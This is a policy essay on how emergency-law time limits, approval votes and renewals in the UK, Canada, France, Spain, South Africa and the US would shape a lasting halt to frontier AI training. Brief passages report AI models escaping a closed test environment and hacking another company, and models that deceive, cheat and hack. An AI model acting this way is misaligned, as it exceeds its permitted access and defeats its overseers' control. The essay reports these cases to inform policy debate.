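# Time limits in emergency law and a lasting halt to frontier AI training

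## What emergency powers, sunset clauses and an AI training halt are

An emergency power is a legal power, wider than the ordinary ones, that a government may use only while an emergency exists or is imminent. Governments have used such powers in wars, strikes, floods, epidemics and banking crises. Most carry time limits, so a minister's order lapses within days, weeks or months unless a legislature approves it, renews it or replaces it with a law. In recent years some researchers and politicians have called on governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems for months or years. An emergency power could start such a halt quickly, but keeping it going is harder.

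In the United Kingdom, for example, the general emergency statute is the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Suppose that on 1 March a senior minister learns that a company is training a model which government scientists think could soon help its users attack the electricity grid. The monarch ordinarily makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, but a minister may make them alone if waiting for an Order would risk serious delay. Parliament does not have to agree first. The minister must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, that the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it, and that the need is urgent. The regulations may prohibit "specified activities", so the minister could specify this training run. Breaching them can be a criminal offence, though the maximum prison term is three months.

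The company stops the run that afternoon, and the minister lays the regulations before Parliament on 2 March. They lapse at the end of 8 March unless both Houses have voted for them by then, and at the end of 30 March even if both have. On 31 March the company may lawfully start again. The minister can make new, identical regulations if the legal conditions still hold. Emergency regulations can override almost any Act of Parliament, but they cannot extend the 30 days, because they cannot amend the part of the 2004 Act that contains that limit.

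(The case is tidier than life would be. Lawyers would argue over whether a training run is an emergency at all, since the Act requires a threat of serious damage to human welfare, to the environment or, through war or terrorism, to security. And Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own, as Smith (2026) points out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, so a British minister might find few such runs within reach.)

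### What can expire

A time limit can apply to the Act that grants an emergency power, to the declaration that an emergency exists, or to the emergency measure, meaning the particular order or regulation made under the power. Legislatures place these limits differently, so a lawyer asked how long a halt can last has to check all three.

The 2004 Act has no end date, but measures made under it expire. Parliament set the Coronavirus Act 2020 itself to expire after two years, with a possible extension of six months. But ministers locked down England under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has neither kind of limit. The House of Lords Constitution Committee found in *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) that the minister can choose how long regulations under the 1984 Act stay in force. Ministers often voluntarily set an end date of six to twelve months.

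Declarations matter more in other countries than in Britain. Under Canada's Emergencies Act, the federal cabinet declares a public order emergency. The declaration expires after 30 days unless the government continues it with Parliament's agreement, and orders made under it expire with it. The British Act of 2004 has no separate declaration. Instead, the regulations open with a statement in which the minister describes the emergency and declares that the conditions for making them are met, and this statement lapses with the regulations. A government trying to sustain a halt can therefore keep a whole set of orders in force with one continuation in Canada, whereas in Britain the minister has to remake the regulations themselves.

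A sunset clause ends a law, a declaration or a measure on a set date unless someone acts to keep it. After that date, the text is no longer law, but whatever people did under it while it was law remains valid. For example, a company fined for breaking a training halt would still owe the money after the halt lapsed.

The layers reflect the difference between primary and secondary legislation. Primary legislation is an Act that the legislature debates and passes. Secondary legislation consists of the regulations and orders that ministers make under powers an Act gives them. A bill typically takes weeks or months to pass both Houses at Westminster, though Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in three sitting days. A minister can sign a regulation in an afternoon, so governments tend to rely more on secondary legislation in emergencies. By the end of the 2019–21 parliamentary session, the Constitution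 Committee counted 425 coronavirus-related instruments, of which 398 fell under procedures that let a measure become law before Parliament receives it.

Legislatures commonly review a measure that a minister has already put into force in one of two ways. Under an approval rule, the measure lapses unless the legislature votes for it. The seven-day rule in the 2004 Act works this way, and so does the British "made affirmative" procedure, which usually gives Parliament 28 or 40 days. Under a disapproval rule, the measure continues unless the legislature votes against it. In the British "made negative" procedure, either House normally has 40 days to annul the measure. If a legislature is too busy or divided to vote, or simply doesn't, a training halt lapses under an approval rule but continues under a disapproval rule.

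Renewal means keeping a measure in force past its expiry date, by extending it or by making a new one in the same terms. A hard cap is a maximum total duration that the executive cannot extend without new legislation. The 2004 Act allows renewal and sets no hard cap, so a British halt could in principle continue through a long series of 30-day regulations, each needing its own justification and votes. Alternatively, the emergency measure could serve as a bridge, staying in force only until ordinary legislation replaces it. The Constitution Committee suggested something like this when it said that the government could have used the 2004 Act at the start of the pandemic, even if only while Parliament passed another law.

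### Why emergency powers have time limits

The old model is the Roman dictatorship. In the early and middle Republic, when a war or a riot seemed too much for the ordinary magistrates, a consul would name a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator commanded for at most six months, with no equal colleague to block him, and was expected by custom to resign earlier if he had finished the job. In Livy's history, Cincinnatus becomes dictator in 458 BC, defeats the Aequi, and resigns on the sixteenth day. The Romans thus combined a hard cap with a condition-based end, a rule that ends a measure when something has happened rather than on a set date. They abandoned the cap in the Republic's last decades, when Sulla became dictator with no fixed term in 82 BC and Caesar took the title for life in 44 BC.

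A six-month limit suited the Roman dictatorship because its tasks had clear endpoints. A military campaign, for example, was usually won or lost within one season. It is much less obvious what event would show that the danger from frontier AI training had passed.

Modern constitutional thinking keeps the Roman idea that emergency power belongs to someone other than the person using it. The Constitution Committee says that "exceptional powers are lent, not granted, by the legislature to the executive", and that the executive should return them as swiftly and completely as possible. Lending implies that the legislature sets a date for their return and that the executive cannot extend the loan alone. On this view, a minister who wants to stop frontier training for two years has to go back to Parliament at some point, however good the original reasons were.

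Ministers also have to act on little evidence in an emergency. One who halts a training run might have an alarming test result, a warning from an employee and the developer's own account, with no time to check any of them. The law may be drafted in a hurry too, and the Constitution Committee warned that short scrutiny raises the risk of legal errors and unintended consequences. An end date forces a later review. The committee valued sunset clauses because they let Parliament reassess a measure once it is clearer how ministers are using it and how well it fits the circumstances. It recommended a presumption that regulations under the 1984 Act expire after three months unless both Houses renew them. But the value of a review depends on what people can learn in the meantime, and 30 days may be too short to find out whether a new kind of model is dangerous.

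The remaining reason is that temporary rules tend to stay. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974, which Parliament passed within days of the Birmingham pub bombings, was due to expire after six months. Parliament repeatedly voted to renew or re-enact it until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced it. A minister who lets a security law lapse takes the blame for the next attack, while the harms of keeping it fall on fewer people and attract less notice. Opponents of an AI pause can fairly expect a "temporary" halt to persist in the same way. Supporters worry that it would end too soon, because AI developers want to resume training and, unlike the people affected by the terrorism laws, are rich and organised.

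### What a training halt stops

To train an AI model, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips, in one or more data centres, to process enormous quantities of text and other data. Over weeks or months, the chips gradually adjust the model's numerical settings, called weights. This process, from start to finish, is called a training run. Frontier training is training at or near the largest scale and highest capability yet reached. A training halt is a legally binding order, under any law, to stop frontier training, whereas a pause is the policy aim of keeping it stopped or limited for months or years. One pause might need several successive halts under different laws.

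A ban on all training would cover spam filters and student coursework, so an order needs a threshold, which lawmakers usually set by the amount of computation or its cost. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A bill in the US House, the AI Kill Switch Act, would generally cover models built with at least $100 million worth of computing power, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A training halt could use either threshold, though neither was written for one. Both would become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. A threshold that covers the dangerous models this year may miss them next year, so a long halt would need someone with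 the power to change it.

The drafter also has to decide which stages of training the order covers. After the main run, companies improve a model through fine-tuning on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. An order that named only the main run would still allow both. Under a narrow halt, companies would keep running existing models for their users, possibly in the same data centres as the halted run.

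Shutting down or withdrawing a model already in use differs from halting training. It affects the public immediately, and the reason for it may disappear within days. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls and the models returned before the end of the month, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. A 30-day power would have covered the whole episode.

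A training halt protects people from a model that does not exist yet, and only while the halt is in force. Developers save copies of a model as they train it. When the order lapses, they can load the last copy and continue, so a 30-day halt with nothing done in the meantime delays the model by roughly 30 days. A shutdown can expire without harm if it lasts long enough for engineers to repair the fault, but the lasting benefit of a halt depends on what is done before it expires, which is why proposed pauses would last months or longer.

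Timing is also the main attraction of a training halt. While a model is in training, its weights are stored in a few buildings under one company's control, so a government can control them with a single order. Once a company has published the weights for anyone to download, no government can recall the copies.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into another AI company. Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model in certain emergencies.

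In the UK, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill in September that would create emergency powers over data centres and dangerous AI systems. He called the powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). An order to close a data centre is the least targeted option, since it would stop training, withdraw models in use and cut off any unrelated customers in the same building. The government rejected the proposal, and the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government also declined to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, after more than 70 MPs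 and peers had asked for one.

The British position has since moved towards supervision rather than a stop. In October the government tabled a clause of its own that, according to Smith, would let it inspect AI companies, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. The 2004 Act is also under review. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Call for Views* (2026) ran from 14 July to 4 October.

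Most of these proposals concern models that already exist, but there is also considerable support in the United States for stopping development. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which half of American adults said that AI development should be paused. It also objects that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. A training halt raises all of those problems, and a lasting one would also have to continue after a thirty-day emergency power expired.

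## How long a training halt would need to last and what an early end costs

How long a training halt must last depends on its purpose. A 30-day order is long enough to investigate one incident, which takes days or weeks. But writing a safety law and hiring people to enforce it takes many months, and more likely years. Some supporters of a pause want frontier training to stay stopped until countries have a verified agreement, or until researchers know how to control superintelligence, and either could take decades.

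### Matching the length to the purpose

A 30-day order can leave too little time, or barely enough, to investigate an incident. On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation of the escape that OpenAI had disclosed in July. A 30-day order signed on the day of the disclosure would have expired by then or been close to expiring. Fixing faults can also take time. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

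A safety regime needs a law first. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US Congress can take several years to act. Hiring staff adds more time, because a regulator has to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the developers, who pay far more.

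Treaties with inspections take even longer. Negotiators began formal work on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980 and finished in 1992, and the treaty took effect in 1997. A badly frightened United States and China might move faster, but they would have to invent much of the verification. Research on the control problem has no timetable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe.

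### What the main proposals ask for

The best-known proposal is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months while they and outside experts wrote shared safety protocols. If the companies would not stop, governments should make them. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and products already on the market could continue. No leading company stopped. When the six months ended that September, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) carried appeals for legislation.

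By October 2025, the Future of Life Institute had stopped setting a time limit. Its Superintelligence Statement, signed by tens of thousands of its supporters, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions could remain unmet for a very long time.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, asks governments to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years, so that countries can build international oversight and researchers can learn to make powerful AI that people control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the control problem for two decades, published a draft treaty in 2025 that sets no fixed period. Its restrictions would last until AI development could continue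 without catastrophic risk. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, as well as some research into better training methods. It would also track AI chips to detect violations.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would pause much later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what timing would be best for people alive now, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Nearly everyone alive will die of age or disease unless medicine improves enormously, so he counts each year of delay as lives lost and often finds even a high chance of catastrophe worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to move quickly to AI that matches people at most mental work and then pause briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor,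 slow to berth". He also worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. If he is right, a government that halts training today is pausing too early. But when he posted the paper online, he stressed that it leaves out other important considerations, including the case for minimising extinction risk regardless of who is alive.

Amodei wants to slow AI development but not halt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on safety. He thinks the 2023 letter made little sense when it was published because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study such behaviour. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026)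 goes further into legislation but still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

A government relying on 30-day orders would need seven in a row to cover the six months in the 2023 letter. It would need 25 if it halted training for the longer of Amodei's two periods, and 244 for ControlAI's 20 years.

### Thirty days against a training run

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expects them to reach a practical limit of around nine months in 2027. That trend implies a run of roughly seven and a half months at the end of 2026, so a 30-day order would cover about an eighth of one run.

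Training runs have a maximum useful length because AI training keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a developer has to finish a model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows more days of training but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If progress multiplies what a given budget can train by a factor g each year, then a run of L years achieves an amount of training proportional to L ÷ gᴸ, which is greatest when L = 1 ÷ ln g. Epoch AI estimates that hardware improves by 1.35 times a year and training methods by 3 times. Multiplying these gives a g of 4.05 and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer planning a longer run would get more training done by starting later.

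This model is simple, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for the limit is about 6 to 14 months. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, had earlier put the maximum at 14 to 15 months. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* reports that past runs mostly stayed within the model's predicted limits, but finds no support for the model's account of how developers choose a run's length. The nine-month figure is therefore better evidence of how long a run could sensibly last than of how companies plan one.

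Delaying a training run by six weeks may well affect a company's market position but hardly change when dangerous capabilities arrive. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training run (pretraining) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That is longer than a British emergency order lasts. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland modelled the same delay and found that it would put back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. In his model, most of the progress comes from the company's research, which continues during the delay.

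### How much training capacity builds up

The effect of a halt depends heavily on how much AI hardware and training methods improve during it. Suppose hardware improves by a factor of h each year and training methods by a factor of a. If a halt of T years slows neither, a developer with the same budget can do (h × a)ᵀ times as much training on the day it ends as on the day it began.

The newest figure for h comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year, so h is 1.49. The value of a is much less certain. Epoch AI used 3 in its work on run lengths, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about 3, from the falling price of using models, which is not quite the same as the cost of training them. A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is about 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

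The table shows the growth in what a fixed budget can train, by length of halt. "Half speed" means that a year's worth of research takes two years, so the calculation uses the square root of a in place of a.

| Training methods during the halt | 30 days | Six months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3, full speed | 1.13 | 2.1 | 20 |
| a = 3, half speed | 1.08 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| a = 10, full speed | 1.25 | 3.9 | 222 |
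| a = 10, half speed | 1.14 | 2.2 | 22 |
| No improvement (chips only) | 1.03 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

After 30 days the build-up is between 3% and 25%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in a training run. After two years it is very large, even on the lower estimate. With a factor of 20, a developer could repeat an eight-month run from before the halt in about twelve days, on new chips that cost as much as the old ones. Resuming from the saved copy of the interrupted model would therefore save little time.

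These figures are rough. With Epoch AI's range for a, from 2 to 50, the two-year figure could be anything from 9 to about 5,500. Hardware also improves unevenly. In the data behind its 49% estimate, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Hardware might not improve at all during a 30-day halt, while a new generation of chips could arrive during a six-month one.

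The calculation also uses a fixed budget, but developers increase theirs. The computation used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year because companies buy more chips and run them for longer, as well as buying better ones. If companies kept expanding at that rate during a halt, 5 would replace h, and with a at 3 the factor would be 225 after two years.

There is good reason to expect a halt to slow research somewhat. According to Epoch AI, some improvements in method help more at larger scale, so much of the measured progress may come from applying a few old ideas to ever bigger runs. In one experiment it describes, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A halt on the largest runs would cut off that source of gains. But better data has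 probably contributed at least as much, and developers can prepare data during a halt.

Existing models can also keep doing research during a halt that covers only frontier training. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. Half speed therefore looks optimistic unless the order also restricts research.

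### What happens when a halt lapses early

Suppose that the training run which the British minister stopped on 1 March still had 90 days to go. If nothing else changes, a 30-day order moves the finish from 30 May to 29 June. If the company's researchers find better methods in the meantime, and can apply them partway through a run, the remaining work takes about 82 days when a = 3, and the delay shrinks to 22 days. When a = 10, the delay shrinks to about 15 days. So the order might delay this model by two weeks to a month, which is enough if investigators have found the fault and the company has fixed it by then.

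An early lapse does more harm when the government was counting on a longer halt. Suppose a country halts frontier training in January 2027 and expects to have a licensing law, with inspectors to enforce it, by January 2029. The legislature loses patience, and the halt lapses in July 2027. Companies immediately start new eight-month runs, with 2.1 to 3.9 times as much training as the same money bought in January. They finish in March 2028, ten months before the inspectors are due to start work.

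The six months did some good, since otherwise the companies might have finished their next models in September 2027, sixteen months ahead of the inspectors. But the country has borne the burden of a halt and still has no rules for the first models after it. Those models will also be a bigger step up from their predecessors than people are used to. If the government had known it would get only six months, it could have passed a shorter law first, perhaps one that required companies to report new training runs and let officials block them.

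### Does a halt store up a jump, and help rivals?

During a halt, chips and ideas accumulate while nobody may use them for a large training run. When the halt ends, developers use them all together, and the first new model is far more capable than anything people have had a chance to test or get used to. This build-up is the basis of a common objection to pauses. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says that halting AI progress and then resuming it in a worse position seems like a blunder.

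The figures in the table are not by themselves an argument against a halt, because chips and methods would have improved anyway and developers would have used each improvement as it came. On the day of restart, developers would be no further ahead than they would have been without a halt, and probably somewhat behind. But a halt removes the intermediate models, which is a loss because people find faults in models by using them, and a fault does less harm in a weak model than in a strong one. This objection is weak against a 30-day halt and fairly strong against a two-year one, particularly if research continues at full speed.

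Supporters of a pause have three main replies. The first is that safety research can catch up during the pause. Amodei argues that researchers can learn a lot from existing models, and a halt frees people to do that work. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, which means making a model act as its developers intend. This shows that a developer can use a delay for safety research, but Anthropic chose its delay, and a company under a government order may be less willing.

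Governments could also limit the build-up. If a halt included a freeze on new AI chips (so that h was 1) and research restrictions that halved the pace of new methods, the two-year factor would fall from 20 to 3, or from 222 to 10 on the higher estimate. MIRI's draft treaty takes roughly this approach. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a milder version, in which companies could use no more than 15% of their computing power to make models more capable. They estimate that if this cap began in January 2027, AI research by AI would become self-accelerating about a year later than it otherwise would. They don't think a year is enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

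The last reply is a staged restart, in which a regulator raises the permitted size of training runs step by step and tests the models at each stage. This would restore the missing intermediate models, but slowly. Suppose that during a two-year halt, the effective training developers could do (counting better methods as well as more computation) grows by a factor of 20, and that the regulator then lets the permitted amount double every three months. Because chips and methods would keep improving during the restart, developers would need another two years and four months to reach the unrestricted level. An emergency order that simply lapses can't stage a restart, because runs of every size become lawful again the day after it ends. The government would need some other law that is still in force after the halt.

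The rivals objection is harder to answer. According to ABC News, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-month halt in the United States alone would use up at least half of that lead, and a two-year halt would use up all of it. Catching up would also become easier during a halt. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a rival could match the halted American models with a quarter of the original computation after six months, and with less than half a percent of it after two years. The same decline would help small American developers who stay under the order's threshold.

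Parrack answers that the American advantage lies more in chips than in research. He puts the country's computing power for AI at about nine times China's, and estimates that a leading American developer, with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, might do research 1.9 times as fast. A country with that advantage can fall back a little and recover. However, he is defending slower research while companies go on selling AI, so his argument applies only partly to a complete halt. If American developers started six months ahead, stopped for six months while Chinese ones continued, and then worked 1.9 times as fast, they would resume level and soon lead again. After a two-year halt, they would resume 18 months behind and need another 20 months to draw level. This assumes that the American chip advantage survives the halt and that Chinese developers keep up their speed on their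 own.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal from. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei also points to other ways of holding China back and supports three bills to that end. These arguments suggest that the United States could halt training for some months without losing too much ground to China. For a halt of several years, I would rather rely on an agreement that binds both countries than on any estimate of how quickly one could catch up with the other.

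### How a known end date changes what companies do

A company that expects to restart training in 30 days keeps its chips, staff and saved copy of the model, and spends the month on work the order still allows, such as preparing data, running small experiments and designing the next run. A narrow order may even speed up this work, because it frees the halted run's chips for experiments.

When a halt is longer, its end date starts to affect investment. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre, the largest kind now in use, takes about two years to build. A company that knows a halt will end in six months would be foolish to cancel one. If nobody knows when the halt will end, lenders may hesitate and companies may order fewer chips, which would slow the build-up. A fixed expiry date protects companies from an endless emergency, but it also encourages them to have as much capacity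 as possible ready for the day training becomes legal again. Each knows its competitors are doing the same, so they are likely to restart together and in a hurry.

A two-year halt made up of 30-day orders needs 24 renewals. If a company gives each renewal a 95% chance, the chance that all of them succeed is only 29%. The company would sensibly plan for an earlier restart, and might decide that its money is better spent lobbying against the next renewal than adapting to a long halt. Foreign governments can make the same forecast. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research at once, partly to show China that it is serious about a deal, but an order that will probably lapse within months gives China a reason to wait.

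A fixed end date also affects how much safety work gets done, because a company may restart that day whether or not it has made its models safer. Anthropic, by contrast, says it will extend its voluntary delay if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory. Amodei's proposed legislation would apply a similar principle to everyone by blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Companies would then have a commercial reason to do safety work, but also a reason to pressure whoever judges it. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power companies use for research.

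## Expiry dates and the first parliamentary vote

A company ordered to halt training would first look to the date of the parliamentary vote, which can come weeks before the emergency regulations expire. Under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, the halt ends unless both Houses of Parliament approve the regulations within a week of receiving them.

### The first thirty days in Britain

The regulations that stopped the training run on 1 March have to describe the emergency, list the parts of the country they cover and provide for a coordinator in each. A halt across the whole United Kingdom would need twelve coordinators, one for each of the nine English regions and one each for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They would have plenty to do in a flood, but most of them would have no frontier training run to coordinate.

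The minister then has to lay the regulations before Parliament, which means formally presenting them to both Houses, "as soon as is reasonably practicable". The Act sets no number of days for this. The seven days for the vote start on the day the regulations are laid, so in the example they run from 2 March to 8 March. A minister who took three days longer to lay the regulations would gain three more days before the vote, though a court might ask the minister to justify the delay.

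Either House can end the halt at this point by voting against the regulations or by not voting on them. The House of Lords has more power here than over an ordinary bill, because the Commons can eventually pass most bills without the Lords' consent but can't pass regulations that way. A defeat doesn't end the halt at once. If the Lords reject the regulations on 4 March, the company still has to wait until 9 March to restart, unless both Houses pass a separate resolution to end the halt sooner.

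The Houses can also amend the regulations if they agree on the change. This power is unusual, because MPs and peers usually have to accept or reject a minister's regulations whole. It could be valuable in a training halt, since a minister who sets a computing threshold in a hurry may well get it wrong. Parliament could raise the threshold to spare university projects, or extend the halt to fine-tuning, without the minister having to draft new regulations.

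Approval by both Houses makes the halt harder for Parliament to stop, because only a vote of both Houses can then end it early. The Lords could block it alone on 8 March, but from 9 March they would need the Commons to agree. The 30 days run from the day the minister made the regulations, not from the vote, so approval on the last possible day adds only 22 days, to the end of 30 March.

Ministers can't avoid the vote by acting during a parliamentary recess. If either House is not due back within five days, counting the day the minister makes the regulations, its Speaker has to arrange for it to meet within that time. The monarch has to do the same if Parliament is between sessions. If a minister halted a training run on 1 August, in the summer recess, the Houses would have to meet by 5 August. If the minister laid the regulations that day, the Houses would have until the end of 11 August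 to vote, so the halt could last at most eleven days without Parliament's approval.

The recall rules don't cover a general election. The monarch dissolves Parliament about five weeks before polling day, and there are no MPs until the election. With no Parliament to receive the regulations, the seven-day period might not begin, which would leave only the 30-day limit. Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) does cover elections, but it only requires Parliament to sit "at the earliest opportunity".

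### What survives when a halt lapses

Anything officials have done under British emergency regulations stays valid after the regulations lapse. This matters because the regulations can do much more than forbid an activity. They can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including providing for property to be confiscated or destroyed, with or without compensation.

If inspectors copied the developer's test results in the first week, the government could keep studying them in April. If inspectors deleted the saved copies of the half-trained model, the company would have to restart training. A developer four months into a run could therefore lose up to four months' work under a power that lasts 30 days, although the minister would have to be satisfied that such a drastic step was proportionate. Locking the company out of its data centre would not have a lasting effect, because officials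 would need another legal reason to keep it closed on 31 March.

Britain's general law on expired legislation also lets prosecutors charge a company after the halt expires for breaking it while it was in force. The U.S. Code's *National emergencies* has a similar rule, under which the end of an emergency doesn't affect pending proceedings, cases about earlier acts or penalties already incurred. Spain's law on states of emergency, BOE's *Ley Orgánica 4/1981* (1981), is weaker. The authorities' emergency powers to punish end with the emergency, and only penalties that are already final survive. On that wording, a company that ignored a halt and appealed against its fine might never have to pay.

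### First expiry dates in other countries

France has one of the shortest limits. Under Légifrance's *Loi n° 55-385 du 3 avril 1955 relative à l'état d'urgence* (1955), ministers can declare a state of emergency by decree, but only a new law can extend it beyond 12 days. During the riots of November 2005, the emergency began on 9 November and was due to end at midnight on the 20th. The Assemblée nationale, the lower house, published a paper on the extension bill which accepted that life was unlikely to return to normal so quickly. The 12-day limit was meant to make Parliament decide whether to extend the emergency, and on 18 November Parliament extended it for three months.

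A first expiry date is therefore better understood as a deadline for the legislature than as a guess about how long the danger will last. An emergency power with a short expiry date can still suit a long problem, provided that legislators can act in time. Some French politicians have doubted that they can. *Amendement n° CL25* (Tourret, 2016) proposed 21 days instead of 12 because the time to prepare and pass a law could seem too tight, but Tourret later withdrew the proposal.

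Spain's government can declare a state of alarm, the mildest of its three kinds of emergency, for up to 15 days. Only the Congress of Deputies, the lower house, can authorise an extension, and it can set conditions. The *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs the votes of a majority of all the Assembly's members, after a public debate. Under the federal statute in govinfo's *War and National Defense*, a US national emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president gives notice in the preceding 90 days that it will continue.

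| Emergency | First expiry | First vote | If nobody votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, emergency regulations | 30 days | Both Houses, within 7 days of laying | Lapses after the 7 days |
| Canada, public order | 30 days | Both Houses, no deadline for the vote | Continues to day 30 |
| Canada, international | 60 days | Both Houses, no deadline for the vote | Continues to day 60 |
| Canada, public welfare | 90 days | Both Houses, no deadline for the vote | Continues to day 90 |
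| Canada, war | 120 days | Both Houses, no deadline for the vote | Continues to day 120 |
| France, state of emergency | 12 days | Parliament passes a law to extend it | Lapses after 12 days |
| Spain, state of alarm | 15 days | Congress of Deputies authorises an extension | Lapses after 15 days |
| South Africa, state of emergency | 21 days | National Assembly extends it | Lapses after 21 days |
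| US, national emergency | One year | None required | Continues if the president gives notice |

In Canada, how long a halt can last before renewal depends on how the government describes the danger. A public order emergency arises from threats to national security and lets the cabinet prohibit the use of specified property, which might include a data centre. A public welfare emergency can arise from an imminent accident and also lets the cabinet control the use of property. A model that foreign spies were about to steal might therefore justify a 30-day halt, while one that was about to escape by itself might justify 90 days. An international emergency would give the cabinet the clearest power, control of "any specified industry or service", but declaring one requires intimidation, coercion or serious force involving another country.

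French law has another time limit that could end a halt for reasons unrelated to AI. A law extending a state of emergency lapses 15 clear days after the government resigns or the president dissolves the National Assembly. French governments fell in December 2024 and September 2025, and a halt that depended on such a law would have needed a new law each time.

### Approval and disapproval

If parliament votes and a simple majority decides, an approval rule and a disapproval rule give the same result. They differ when it doesn't vote, or when one side needs more than a simple majority.

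Suppose that 170 members of a 400-member assembly support a training halt, 150 oppose it and 80 are away or undecided. Under an approval rule that counts only the votes cast, the halt survives. Under South Africa's rule for a first extension, it needs 201 votes and fails, because every absent member in effect votes against it. If 170 members oppose the halt and 150 support it, it fails under either approval rule, but under a disapproval rule it continues for as long as the government can keep the question off the agenda. British governments often can, because they control most of the House of Commons' time, so a motion to annul a minister's regulations may never be debated.

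AI companies would therefore lobby differently under each rule. Under the British seven-day rule, they would only need to win over one House within the week or delay its vote until the week is over. Under a disapproval rule, they would have to persuade someone to force a vote and then win it.

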